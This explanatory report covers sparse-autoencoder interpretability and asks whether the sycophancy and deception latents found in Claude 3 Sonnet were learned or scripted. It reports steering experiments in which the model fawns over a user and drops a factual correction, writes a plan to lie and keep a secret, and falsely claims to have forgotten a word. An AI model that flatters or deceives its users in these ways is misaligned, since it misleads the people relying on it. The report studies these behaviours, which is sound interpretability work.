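# Are the Sycophancy and Deception Features Found Inside Language Models Learned or Scripted?

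## What are these features, and what could "scripted" mean?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Its predictions depend on its weights, usually billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts automatically until the predictions are good. Someone reading the weights would learn almost nothing about why the model gave a particular reply, so interpretability researchers look for more readable descriptions of what happens inside. One of their main tools since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder, which splits the model's internal activity into a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time.

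Some of those units respond to familiar themes. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found units for sycophancy and for deception inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts or merits warrant. Asking whether the model learned such units or somebody scripted them involves about six separate questions, which can have different answers.

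### From text to activations

Before a model computes anything, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings, often a whole common word, sometimes a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The model has one list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and it looks up the list for every token in the input. These lists then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from that list, computes something and adds the result back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the token's original list and everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a score for each possible next token.

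In this report, an activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. The list has a few hundred numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. We can picture it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, which lets us talk about directions. Each layer has attention heads that move information between tokens, so the activation at the word "brilliant" can differ between a critic's review of a film and an assistant's reply to somebody's first poem. Without this movement, a single token's activation could not represent anything as abstract as flattery.

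Language models are trained in two broad stages. Pretraining runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues documents and has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training then turns it into an assistant using demonstrations, preferences between answers, or rewards. Templeton and colleagues examined a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that had been through both stages (they note that the method also works on the base model), so finding a unit in it doesn't tell us which stage the unit came from.

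### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron, a single unit inside a layer whose output is one number, sometimes has one clear meaning, but often it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. There is no reason to expect the individual coordinates of the residual stream to mean anything, because one could rotate its whole space, rotate the weights of every layer that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

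The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the network represents by a direction, and the activation extends further in that direction when the property is more strongly present. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians.

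Fitting in the extra features causes interference. For example, five directions in a plane can be spaced 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, reading along either direction gives 1.31 instead of 1, because each arrow points partly along the other. Errors like this do little harm if the features are sparse, meaning absent from most tokens, because two sparse features seldom appear together.

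Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case exactly. Two independent features, each either present (1) or absent (0), are stored in a single number by subtracting the second from the first. A result of +1 means only the first is present, −1 means only the second is, and 0 is read as neither. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0. If each feature occurs on one token in a hundred, both occur together on one in ten thousand. At that frequency, a decoder that handles positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A purely linear decoder never recovers more than 50%, however rare the features are. A simple linear readout can therefore fail to find a feature even though the information is there.

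In toy cases, networks do end up with such arrangements by themselves. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were absent 80% of the time, the networks kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. These were tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and the team thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real ones.

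Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues give a simple example: if two features stored along perpendicular directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, although the features don't overlap and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues show that the training objective can also favour polysemantic neurons. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must deal with four mutually exclusive features, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to two without distinguishing between them, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to two. Both examples are reasons to search for directions rather than rely on individual neurons.

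### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that does this search. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record its activations at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few components, called latents, chosen from a very large set. The language model's weights stay fixed. Each latent $i$ has a direction $d_i$ in activation space.

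The SAE's first half, the encoder, decides how active each latent is on a given activation $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The weights $w_i$ and the offset $b_i$ are numbers that the SAE learns. The dot product measures how far $x$ points along $w_i$, and ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A latent is thus either off or active to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant $b$:

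$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training then adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the recorded activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes latent activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula assumes that all directions have length 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. Some later designs drop this penalty and instead use a learned threshold or allow only a fixed number of active latents.

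A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the penalty on total strength. Suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the constant $b$ is zero. We can build the activation from the two axis directions, (1, 0) at strength 1.2 and (0, 1) at strength 1.6, or from the single direction (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1, at strength 2.0. The encoder can produce the strength for the single direction with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and no offset, since the dot product is 0.72 + 1.28 = 2.0. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the total strength is 2.8 in the first and 2.0 in the second, so the loss is lower for the single direction.

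Whether the SAE uses one latent or two depends on the sparsity penalty and on how often activations of this kind occur in the recorded text, not on anything in the activation itself. If the language model uses the two axes for two separate properties, but these always occur together in the same proportion, the penalty favors merging them into one latent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states that if two true features always occur together, no method that works from reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. It therefore calls the directions that an SAE finds "candidate feature directions".

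The numbers in real use are much larger. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of just 512 neurons, recorded 8 billion activations, and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. No one tells the SAE to look for Korean or flattery, and the latents are named only after training.

### Naming a latent and testing what it does

There are thousands or millions of latents, too many to name by hand, so researchers use a second language model to describe them. The standard procedure goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which applied it to neurons. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* summarizes its three steps. First, the second model is given passages marked with the unit's activity and writes a description of the unit. Then it uses that description to predict how active the unit will be on each token of some text.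 Finally, researchers compare the predictions with the real values. The correlation between the two is the auto-interpretability score, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means the description doesn't help.

A plausible description of a feature can still score poorly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists the first five latents from one layer of a small model. The description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. "Legal terms and court case references" sounds just as plausible but scored 0.19, and "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than a useless description would.

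*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that takes less compute, called detection, in which the second model only has to say whether a whole passage activates the latent. The paper also reports that the choice of example passages matters a good deal. If the model that writes the description sees only the passages with the highest activity, it tends to produce a specific description that fits those passages but misses many of the others that activate the latent. Anyone who names a latent after its top twenty examples runs the same risk.

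The score of a particular latent does not seem very reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same latents in two models while varying the body of text, the random sample of passages, the model that writes the description, and its wording. Average scores moved fairly little, but individual scores moved so much that, on three of the four kinds of score they tried, the ten best latents in one random sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would give. Zero is also the wrong baseline, because *Jumping Ahead* (2024) reports a clearly positive average even for an SAE with random, untrained weights, although it is markedly lower than for trained SAEs. These scores are therefore safer as a summary of many latents than as evidence for a claim about a single one, such as "the sycophancy feature".

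A description of this kind also covers only the input text. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. Finding out which requires intervening in the model while it runs.

Steering means changing the activation along a chosen direction while the model runs and watching how the output changes. One can add some multiple of $d_i$, or one can fix the latent at a set value $c$, which researchers call clamping:

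$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

Ablation removes the latent by clamping it at zero. In the example above, ablating the direction (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0), and clamping it at 5 gives (3, 4). In practice an SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. The formula leaves the part the SAE misses unchanged, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does in its ablations. Otherwise we couldn't separate the effect of removing the latent from the effect of the SAE's errors.

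In an ablation, Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that was active almost only on apostrophes. The next-token score that fell most was that of "s", as one would expect if the model uses the latent to continue "let'" with "let's". Strong steering is harder to interpret than this ablation. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) notes that researchers typically have to clamp latents at values outside their normal range, and that extreme values often produce nonsense, such as the same token repeated. An effect that appears only at such values shows what the direction can do to the model but reveals much less about what it normally does.

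A probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property they have labelled in advance, such as whether a statement is false. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. In the grammatical-concepts work just mentioned, some latents strongly affected a probe's output but had no comparable effect on the text the model produced.

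### "Cluster", "latent" and "feature"

People sometimes call these units clusters, a word that can mean at least three things. It can mean a single latent, or a family of latents with similar directions and related meanings. Such families often arise through feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. It can also mean units grouped because their written descriptions are similar. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a blog post on the OpenAI work, Willison quotes OpenAI's procedure of turning every description into a vector, clustering the vectors and having GPT-4 name each cluster. This last sense concerns the descriptions more than the model. Many latents are active on the same token, so "cluster" is also misleading in suggesting that the SAE sorts texts into bins.

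Many papers use "feature" both for a unit of the SAE, with its direction, and for a direction that the language model itself uses to represent something. This makes it easy to treat "the SAE has a latent that responds to flattery" as if it meant "the model has a representation of flattery". It is clearer to call the first a latent and keep "feature" for the second. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines a latent as a learned feature "of the SAE rather than a feature of the data". Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction between unknown "network features", which they suppose generated the activations, and "dictionary features", which the SAE learns and which one hopes will match them.

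The stricter sense of "feature" is also unsettled. In their work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last definition but admitted that it was slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They found similar latents in different models, which they thought favoured the first view.

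### Six questions in one

A feature is scripted, or hardcoded, if a person wrote it directly as a rule in the software, as text that the model receives, or as a weight set by hand. Choosing the training text or rewarding polite answers doesn't count as scripting in this sense, because these choices influence what training produces without specifying any direction in the model's activations.

Even if nobody wrote the unit, the model may not have learned it. A network with random weights already turns different tokens into different activations, and an SAE can pick up regularities in those activations that come from the text rather than from training. Finding out whether a unit would also appear in an untrained model therefore takes a separate experiment.

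The SAE may also contribute something, as it did when the penalty favored one direction over two. High interpretability scores don't rule this out. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs with directions held close to their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones. A description can therefore fit a latent well even if the SAE has hardly learned the latent's direction.

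Later layers may also not use a direction, even if it carries good information. Shi and colleagues make finer distinctions, on a scale of six claims about a feature. From lowest to highest, the claims are that the activation contains some information about the feature; that a decoder of a stated type can read it accurately; that a method recovers the feature's actual direction; that the model behaves as before when its activations are replaced with the reconstruction; that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route; and that the whole account correctly predicts the results of new interventions. Evidence for one claim need not support another. For instance, one can read a feature accurately without having found the model's own direction for it.

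A latent's name can be wrong, because a person or a second model chose it after looking at examples. A latent named "deception" could be active on crime novels. Even when the name fits, Templeton and colleagues caution against reading too much into the existence of latents for lying or deception, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

The remaining question is when a feature is learned. A direction that responds to flattery might arise in pretraining, from flattery on the internet, or only later, when developers train the model to please its users. Both count as "learned", but they would have different implications for anyone studying what assistant training does to a model.

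An invented case shows how these questions can have different answers for the same latent. Imagine that an automatic labeller has named a latent "enthusiastic praise" because the passages where it is most active are gushing reviews. The name is wrong, because the latent is active on every exclamation mark, including the one in "Fire!". Nobody wrote the latent, and one much like it would appear in an untrained network, since the exclamation mark has its own list of numbers there too. It isn't an artifact of the SAE either, as a simple average over exclamation marks would give nearly the same direction. The trained model does use it, since ablating it makes the model less likely to start the next word with a capital. There is no single answer to when it was learned, because some direction for the exclamation mark existed in the random starting weights, but the model only began using it to predict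 capitals during pretraining.

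## How did researchers find features for sycophantic praise, deception and summarisation?

The best-known latents for sycophancy and deception come from a single study, which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2024. Earlier work with SAEs had used much smaller language models, and the model that Bricken and colleagues studied had only one layer. Templeton's team wanted to know whether the method would work on a commercial model, so they applied it to the same version of Claude 3 Sonnet that customers were using. The method produced millions of latents, many of them easy to describe. The team found the latents for flattery and secrecy by searching for anything that might matter for safety.

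### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team recorded activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream has fewer numbers per token than the neuron layers, so an SAE takes less compute to train on it. All earlier layers add to the residual stream, so a feature that several of them build together appears in one place.

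They trained three SAEs on these activations, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Researchers often call such a set of latents a dictionary, and 1M/847723 means latent number 847,723 in the 1-million dictionary. In all three SAEs, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

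The team counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which had about 12 million working latents out of 34 million.

Most of the working latents did not closely match any single neuron. Templeton and colleagues compared each latent in a random subset of the smallest dictionary with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of these latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

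### Searching millions of latents

Claude wrote the descriptions of the latents, and the team used them like variable names in a program, to see at a glance what a latent might be about.

The team mainly searched by writing a prompt about a topic and seeing which latents were most active on a particular token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latent was one for that bridge. The next four included one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. But the most active latents often have to do with punctuation or syntax, so the team also used sets of prompts, and kept only the latents that were active on all the prompts about the topic and inactive on "negative" prompts that lacked it. Claude wrote some of these prompts, for example when the team asked for cases of AIs pretending to be good. The team also looked at latents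 whose directions were close to that of a latent they already knew.

A further method, called attribution, ranks latents by their estimated effect on the output. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the model's scores for two possible next tokens. The attribution of latent $i$ is

$$a_i = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x (s_A - s_B)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how the gap between the two scores changes when we nudge the activation in any direction. Its dot product with $d_i$ gives the change for a nudge along the latent's direction, and multiplying that by the latent's strength estimates how much of the gap would disappear if we ablated the latent. Ablation measures the effect directly but requires a separate run of the model for every latent.

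Attribution matters because the most active latents are often not the most influential. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and compared "Sacramento" with "Albany" as completions. The five latents with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, roughly the steps of the inference. But the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten that attribution ranked highest. The team acknowledges that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, but it is still a good reason not to assume that the most active latents in a flattering passage make the model flatter.

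All of these methods start from a topic that somebody has in mind. The published list therefore shows that such latents exist in the dictionaries, but it gives very little evidence of how prominent they are among the other 12 million.

The team also had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well the descriptions of four latents fitted the text that activated them, using a scale from 0 to 3 and about a thousand activations per latent. The latents were for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure, and the team had picked them because they were straightforward. Strong activations fitted the descriptions well. The team found it harder to measure how reliably a latent is active when its topic is present. The test did not include the latents for sycophantic praise and secrecy, and the evidence for those comes from their top examples and from steering.

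### The sycophantic praise latent

The top examples for latent 1M/847723 are mostly lines of dialogue, and their formatting makes them look like film or television subtitles. One speaker toasts the "greatest, and most popular Emperor Nero", another tells his master, "Your wisdom is unquestionable", and a third addresses somebody as "your Czarness". The team took its examples from The Pile and Common Crawl, two public collections of text that do not include the conversations Anthropic used to train Claude as an assistant. The name "sycophantic praise" is therefore based on people flattering their superiors, and a reader has to infer that the latent is related to an AI flattering its user.

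Steering gives some support to that inference. A user tells Claude that they have come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses". By default, Claude replied that the saying is a well-known idiom from at least the 1800s, although still a good one. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the latent at 5, Claude called the saying brilliant, predicted that it would be remembered as one of the greatest utterances in history, and told the user: "You are an unmatched genius". (One figure prints the latent's number as 844723, presumably a typo.)

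The tone became fawning between those replies, and the correction of the user's false claim disappeared. If the latent only recognised flattery in other people's dialogue, there would be no obvious reason for steering it to cause either change. But this is one prompt, and the 5 means five times the highest value the latent reached anywhere in the SAE's training text, which the team applied at every token. They suspect that steering needs such extreme values because they changed one latent at a time, while related latents would normally be active alongside it. Finding out whether Claude's everyday flattery depends on this latent takes other experiments.

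The same study describes two other latents under the heading of sycophancy. Latent 34M/19922975 responds to people claiming common ground, as in "I'm an orphan too", and 34M/19415708 responds to sarcastic praise, such as telling someone that their brain is so big it sticks out of their ears. Sarcastic praise has its own latent even though its vocabulary is much the same as that of sincere flattery. Templeton and colleagues chose the headings themselves, and their appendix lists the "I'm an orphan too" latent under deception and social manipulation. Referring to a single "sycophancy feature" hides these choices about how to group latents.

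The team also checked whether they needed an SAE. They had found some latents using only one or two positive and negative example texts. From the same texts, they calculated a simpler direction by subtracting the average activation on the negative examples from the average on the positive ones, and steered with it. Among seven cases in which the latent had worked, the simpler direction did about as well in two (gender bias and agreement) and failed in five, including sycophancy and secrecy. This isn't a strong test, because one or two examples are very few to build a direction from. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that, with more examples, other ways of building steering directions may match or beat latents.

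### Secrecy, inner conflict and honesty

The study also found several latents for deception rather than one. The appendix lists separate latents for people who trick others, entities that are deceived, institutions that mislead the public, people who lie about what they have done, and things that seem harmless but are dangerous underneath. Claude wrote most of these descriptions, and nearly all of them concern deception as a topic of the text. The top examples for "treacherous turns" (34M/29589962) include an internet platform that introduces advertisements once it dominates its market and a prosecutor who breaks his promise after a confession.

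The examples for the secrecy latent (1M/268551) range from black-ops units to somebody donating under a pseudonym. The team gave Claude a scratchpad to reason in before answering and clamped this latent at 5. Claude then wrote out a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret, even though many of the latent's top examples involve no lie. We can't tell from this whether the direction itself represents lying or whether steering strongly towards secrecy leads to lies indirectly.

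Templeton and colleagues also tried to correct an untruthful answer. They asked Claude to forget a word they had given it. A language model can't do this, because the word remains in its input and the attention heads can still read it. By default, Claude said it had forgotten the word. The team looked at which latents were active just before this reply and noticed 1M/284095, whose top examples are about inner conflict, such as a man "in a terrible quandary" or someone who feels torn over an arbitration clause. When they clamped this latent at twice its maximum before the final reply, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget information. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty (1M/560566) also produced a truthful answer.

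The experiment establishes that, for this prompt, at least two different directions could turn a false answer into a true one. The inner conflict latent may have been responding to a lie, with the truth and the instruction in conflict, but it could also have been active simply because the request was awkward. Claude may have been playing along, as people do when someone tells them to forget what they just heard. None of the deception latents appeared in the team's account.

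Similarly, when the team asked Claude questions about itself, such as "How are you doing?", some latents activated that were not active on a question about the weather. One was for people giving positive but insincere replies such as "I'm fine", and another was for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding that the model has malicious goals. They suggest, for instance, that it may use a latent for harmful AI when explaining that its training was meant to make it harmless.

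### Neighbourhoods of related latents

Researchers usually measure how close two latents are by cosine similarity, which is 1 if their directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the strict sense, a cluster is a group of latents with high similarity to one another.

Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. The latents around one for immunology formed distinct groups for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and laboratory techniques. Latents for legal and social immunity formed another group, well away from the medical ones.

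The neighbourhood of the inner-conflict latent has no such clear divisions. Latents for balancing trade-offs lie near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, but fairly far from those for guilt and emotional struggle. In its plain-language announcement of the study, Anthropic also mentions nearby latents for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22".

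Some of this arrangement comes from feature splitting, so it depends on the size of the dictionary. A single San Francisco latent in the 1-million dictionary corresponds to two latents in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the largest. Other neighbours do not come from splitting, such as a group of earthquake latents that appears near the bridge in the two larger dictionaries but has no counterpart there in the smallest.

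### Other languages and images

A latent that responded only to certain English strings would be a poor candidate for a concept. Templeton and colleagues tested the Golden Gate Bridge latent on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every example they show, this latent had the highest average activation of any. The sentences share almost no tokens, so the language model must have mapped them to a similar direction by the middle layer.

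Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, and the latent also responded to pictures of the bridge, even though the SAEs were trained only on text. A latent for backdoors in computer code was active on photographs of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. I find it hard to see how a latent that had only picked up common word patterns could do this.

The worked examples concern bridges and backdoors, though, and the study doesn't repeat the exercise for sycophantic praise or secrecy.

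### The team's own cautions

Templeton and colleagues were not surprised to find these latents. Any model that learns from a wide range of text will have been trained on many stories about betrayal, yes-men and killer robots, and it needs some way of representing them to predict how they continue. For the same reason, the researchers don't think the latents should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. Anthropic says the presence of the praise latent means that Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be.

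The SAEs' training text was similar to parts of Claude's pretraining data and contained no conversations in Claude's assistant format. If post-training had created a direction for flattering users that was active only in such conversations, these SAEs would have had little chance of finding it. They could find a direction for flattery in general text, which the assistant might or might not also use.

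The dictionaries are also far from complete. Claude could name every London borough when asked, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept has its own latent depends heavily on how often it occurs. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of getting a latent if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents, or a little under one in 12 million for the largest. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working latents. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether the frequency that matters is in Claude's training text or the SAE's, because the two were so similar.

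Failing to find a latent for a concept doesn't mean that the model lacks the concept. For example, the model could represent New York City through one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State.

### The evidence on summarisation

It is hard to find a primary source that reports a latent dedicated to summarisation. Templeton and colleagues name none, but they describe only a tiny fraction of their latents, so there may well be one among the rest. Researchers would also have to check carefully what such a latent represented. A latent for the task of summarising would have to be active while the model condenses a document, whatever words the document contains, whereas one that is active on phrases like "in short" would mark summaries in a text.

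One latent in the Claude study, 1M/697189, appears to represent the operation of addition. It is active on the name of a function in computer code if the function adds numbers, but inactive on the same name if the function multiplies them. It is also active on a function that calls another function that adds. When the team clamped the latent at 5 and asked Claude for the output of code that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

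Templeton and colleagues compare this latent to function vectors, which researchers find without an SAE. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs "hot: cold" and "tall: short", followed by "early:". The prompt doesn't name a task, so the model has to infer from the pairs that it should give the opposite. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry most of this information.

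To find the heads, one runs the model on a contrast prompt that doesn't demonstrate the task, substitutes one head's output from prompts that do, and measures how much more likely the right answer becomes. Let $H$ be the set of heads with the largest effects, and $\bar{a}_h$ the average output of head $h$ over many prompts that demonstrate the task. The function vector is their sum:

$$v = \sum_{h \in H} \bar{a}_h$$

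To test the vector, researchers then add $v$ to the residual stream at a single layer, on the last token of an unrelated prompt, as *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes. If the vector works, a model given only "slow:" answers "fast". Todd and colleagues got strong effects in the middle layers, including in ordinary prose that looked nothing like the original lists. The vectors often contained information about which words were possible answers, but this information alone was not enough to rebuild the vectors. Adding two vectors together could, to some extent, make the model perform a more complex task.

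Hendel and colleagues found something similar in the same year and called it a task vector. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that Hendel's team took the vector directly from the residual stream after the model had read the examples, rather than selecting attention heads, and inserted it into another run. The team proposed that the model first works out a representation of the task and then applies it to the new question.

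Later work suggests that the two methods find much the same thing, at least in some models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from newer models, using between 16 and 80 heads depending on the model, and found that they behaved much like task vectors. However, the function vectors failed to make Google's Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples.

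The numbers in a function vector come from the model's own activations and are not written by hand. Researchers do choose the task and the prompts in advance, which they don't do when training an SAE. Function vectors are decent evidence that models form internal representations of tasks. They are weaker evidence about summarisation, because giving an opposite takes one word, whereas a summary takes many tokens and repeated decisions about what to leave out.

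Summarisation may not correspond to a single latent. *SAIF* (2025) presents a method for steering how models follow instructions, and gives summarisation as an example of an instruction type it could target. The paper hypothesises that this steering needs a set of latents, because an instruction combines several high-level features and SAEs tend to split features too finely. If that is right, a search for a single summarisation latent could fail even in a model that represents the task well.

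## Did anyone write these features into the model?

No one wrote these features into the model. Two training runs, one for the language model and one for the SAE, produced the direction behind the sycophantic praise latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, and people only named it. But people do write other things that affect a chatbot's replies, including instructions about flattery, so a flattering answer can still have a scripted cause.

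### Where the weights come from

A language model's weights start out as random numbers, and a procedure called gradient descent changes them. At each step, the training software runs the model on some text, measures how bad its predictions were, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have made them better. If θ stands for all the weights and L for the loss (the measure of how bad the predictions were), one step is

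$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and η is a small step size engineers choose. In pretraining, the loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next.

Suppose a model considers only two continuations after "Your poem is", "brilliant" at 20% and "fine" at 80%, and the training text has "brilliant". The loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. Its gradient is −0.8 for the score of "brilliant" and +0.8 for the score of "fine". If we could adjust the scores directly, a step of size 0.5 would raise the score of "brilliant" by 0.4 and lower the score of "fine" by the same amount, and the probability of "brilliant" would rise to about 36%. In a real model the scores depend on billions of weights, so the software works backwards from the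 scores to calculate the change for each weight.

At each training step, a formula sets the model's new weights. No engineer picks them, and the formula has no term for flattery. If a direction for flattery in the model's activations makes it easier to predict what a courtier says next, training can produce that direction over many steps because it lowers the loss.

The SAE's weights also come from gradient descent on a loss with no term for any concept. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls the method unsupervised.

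People can edit the list of descriptions afterwards. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire that has 65,536 latents but only 61,521 descriptions. They suggest Goodfire may have removed many harmful features. Removing them from the list affects which latents a reader can see, but it doesn't add any to the model.

Researchers have more control when they build a steering direction from labelled examples, as Templeton's team did for comparison. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) built one from 450 multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that agrees with the user's stated opinion and one that disagrees. They chose in advance what the direction should separate, but its numbers still come from the model.

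### Transformers that people do write

People can write features into a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-written program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to what transformer layers can do.

One of their programs calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It first creates a variable called `is_x`, which is 1 for an "x" and 0 for anything else, and then averages that variable over all positions up to the current one. For the input "xacx", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1, and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

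To compile the program, Tracr builds a graph of its operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation separately, using a library of components that the team built by hand. Operations on single tokens become small neural networks that act as lookup tables or approximate a function, and operations that move information between tokens become attention heads. Finally, Tracr assigns the components to layers and fills in the weight matrices. The finished model has a residual stream of 14 numbers per token. Twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the answer.

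The direction for `is_x` is fully hardcoded, since it exists only because somebody typed that variable into a program. Compiled models also differ in structure from trained ones. Tracr gives every variable its own perpendicular direction throughout the network, so there is no superposition. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), compiled models contain only the components their program needs and use only hard attention, in which a head either takes a token into account or ignores it.

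Lindner and colleagues also made a hybrid in which people wrote the computation but training chose the directions that represent its features. They froze the compiled weights and used gradient descent to train a single matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition.

To build Claude this way, somebody would first need a program that can hold a conversation as well as Claude does. Nobody knows how to write one, which is the main reason developers train language models.

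### The scripted parts of a chatbot

A chatbot is a language model surrounded by ordinary software, and people have scripted much of that software.

The developer writes a system prompt, which the software places before the conversation. A chat template adds markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Many products also have filters that check the user's message before the model reads it or the reply before the user sees it. A filter may be a list of forbidden words or a trained classifier, but a person usually decides what happens when it is triggered. Often the software replaces the model's reply with a fixed message, whose wording no latent in the language model can explain.

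The model processes a system prompt as tokens and computes activations for it, as it does for any other text. If a developer uses the prompt to ask for warmth, a flattery latent might well become more active. But the prompt can't create the latent's direction, because it doesn't change the weights. The effect disappears if the developer deletes the prompt.

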